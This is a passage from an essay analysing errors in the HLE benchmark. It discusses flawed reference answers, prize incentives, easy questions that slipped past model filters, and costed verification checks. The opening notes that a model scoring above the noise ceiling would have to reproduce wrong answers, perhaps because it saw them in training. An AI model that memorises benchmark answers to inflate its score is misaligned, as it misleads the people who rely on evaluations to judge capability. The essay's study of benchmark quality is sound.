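The organisers have continued to revise HLE through HLE-Rolling, a version they update with corrections from outside experts. Scale Labs describes it as a replacement for the original once models reach its "noise ceiling". If 18% of the reference answers are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores 82%. To score higher, a model has to reproduce some of the mistakes, perhaps because it has seen the answers in training.

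The September 2026 version of HLE-Rolling also replaces some easy questions with harder ones that the organisers had kept private. The harder questions came from the same submission process, so a similar share of them probably contained errors before any later checks.

HLE-Diamond is a smaller set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge, that the makers cleaned and refined with help from researchers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, warns in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that HLE-Diamond scores are not directly comparable with its earlier HLE scores. This is partly because 272 of the HLE-Diamond questions include images, while the company's earlier tests used only the 2,158 text questions.

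The full HLE has 342 image questions. If all 272 image questions in HLE-Diamond came from that set, the makers kept 80% of the image questions and 34% of the text questions, so a model's score could change because of the different mix of questions as well as the removal of errors. Artificial Analysis gives no error rate for HLE-Diamond. An audit by experts who had no part in the cleaning would show how much better it is than the full HLE.

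### Whether the prizes caused the errors

FutureHouse blames the incentives. Writers had to show that models failed their questions, but nobody had to show that the answers were right. FutureHouse believes this encouraged trick questions so convoluted that they confused their own writers and reviewers.

The reasoning is plausible. If reviewers can't tell in five minutes whether an answer has been checked carefully, a writer who spends another hour checking it hardly improves the chance of winning. Using that hour to try new versions of the question on the models could turn a rejected question into a candidate for $5,000.

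But the organisers gave prizes only to the questions they considered best, not to every question that models failed. At most 550 questions won money, so at least 1,950 of the final 2,500 earned their writers only co-authorship, though those writers may still have hoped for a prize. Comparing error rates among the $5,000 questions, the $500 questions and the rest would help show whether money mattered, but Zhai and colleagues break down the errors by subject, not by prize.

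Ordinary carelessness and model filtering could together have produced a similar error rate without any prizes. By the Bayes calculation for difficulty filters, if 5% of the 70,000 attempts came with wrong answers and the models failed all of those, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter, or 27%. The estimate is rough because the 70,000 attempts include repeated tries at the same question.

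The faults that Zhai and colleagues found also look more like carelessness than trickery. In computer science, 95% of the defects in question text were formatting errors that distorted the meaning, such as broken mathematical notation. Formatting errors were the most common defect in the text of mathematics and chemistry questions too. A writer has no obvious reason to break notation on purpose, although a model may well answer a question with broken notation incorrectly, which would let the question pass the filter.

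Short reviews explain why the errors stayed in, but not how they arose. Writers also make many errors without a large prize fund, as the ambiguous drafts for BrowseComp-ZH showed, though that team removed the ones it found before release. Most of HLE's error rate therefore probably comes from a strict model filter followed by a weak check of the answers, while the prizes may have affected the kinds of questions people submitted.

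### Questions that are easier than they look

Prizes can also attract questions that are easier than the filter suggests. The easiest way to write a question that models fail is to find a quirk in the models, such as a word they misread or a textbook rule they apply too readily. An expert might answer such a question in a minute, and the next generation of models might also get it right.

Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose that 95% of the time, at least one of the test models answers a question correctly. A writer who tries ten rewordings has a 40% chance of finding one that every model gets wrong, if the results are independent. That version passes the filter mostly by luck, and the same models might answer it correctly if the organisers tested it again.

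The corrected scores offer some support for this argument. After the repairs, Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the changed questions and about 24% on the rest, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 16 points higher on the changed questions. Each model should have scored about the same on both groups if the faulty questions had been as hard as the others. Many of the changed questions seem to have been fairly easy but looked hard because the reference answer was wrong.

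The difference has other possible explanations. The unchanged questions include the undecided ones, some of which must also have wrong answers. If all the undecided questions were as faulty as the changed ones had been, only Grok 4.1 would still show a clear gap. Zhai and colleagues also used AI models to find suspicious answers and suggest corrections, so their repairs may favour questions that models can answer. Running the models from the original filter on the corrected questions would be a better test, because it would show which questions had been easy from the start.

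The makers' own revisions also suggest that some questions were too easy. They removed questions that a quick web search could answer, which had passed the filter because the test models had no search tools. They later replaced other questions that they described as easy.

None of this shows that most of HLE is easy, since the strongest model Zhai and colleagues tested still got about half of the corrected questions wrong. But a writer who only sees that models failed can't tell a deep question from a quirky one. Attempts by other experts in the field would have revealed the difference, at least for questions an expert could finish in an hour or two.

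### What a screen could have prevented

An entry screen for HLE would have been difficult to design. The organisers wanted new questions because models had already reached expert level on the popular benchmarks, so they had no obvious benchmark to match. They could still have asked each writer to attempt several early submissions by others in their field. A chemist who loses an hour to undefined notation or a missing condition is likely to check for both in the next question they write. Solving such questions might also have taught writers to recognise trivia, and would have given the organisers human solve rates to compare with the models' results.

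In some subjects, wrong answers were a larger problem than faulty question text. Among the mathematics and biology questions that failed the first check in *HLE-Verified*, the text was sound in more than 92% of cases, but 37% to 38% of the answers were wrong. The person who wrote the ampoule question would have made the same mistake after solving ten excellent questions on other subjects. A screen might turn away some careless writers, but these writers were mostly experts working in their own fields, who can still make mistakes.

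To catch wrong reference answers, someone else has to solve the questions without seeing those answers. An expert working this way on the speculative decoding question would probably have answered 1, and the disagreement would have exposed the problem. This check works less well when people share a misleading source. Two solvers who both found the pharmacy slide would have agreed on one hour, and only a verifier who opened the standard itself would have noticed the distinction between vials and ampoules.

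Such checks would have been affordable. If two experts had each spent an hour on every one of the 2,500 final questions, at an assumed $50 an hour, the cost would have been $250,000, half of the prize fund. Checking all 13,000 candidates the same way would have cost $1.3 million. The organisers could have used the short reviews to choose a shortlist, then paid for independent solutions to those questions. They could also have withheld each prize until the solvers agreed with the writer's answer, much as *QuALITY* made its bonus depend on untimed readers' answers. Writers would then have had a financial reason to check their answers before submitting them.
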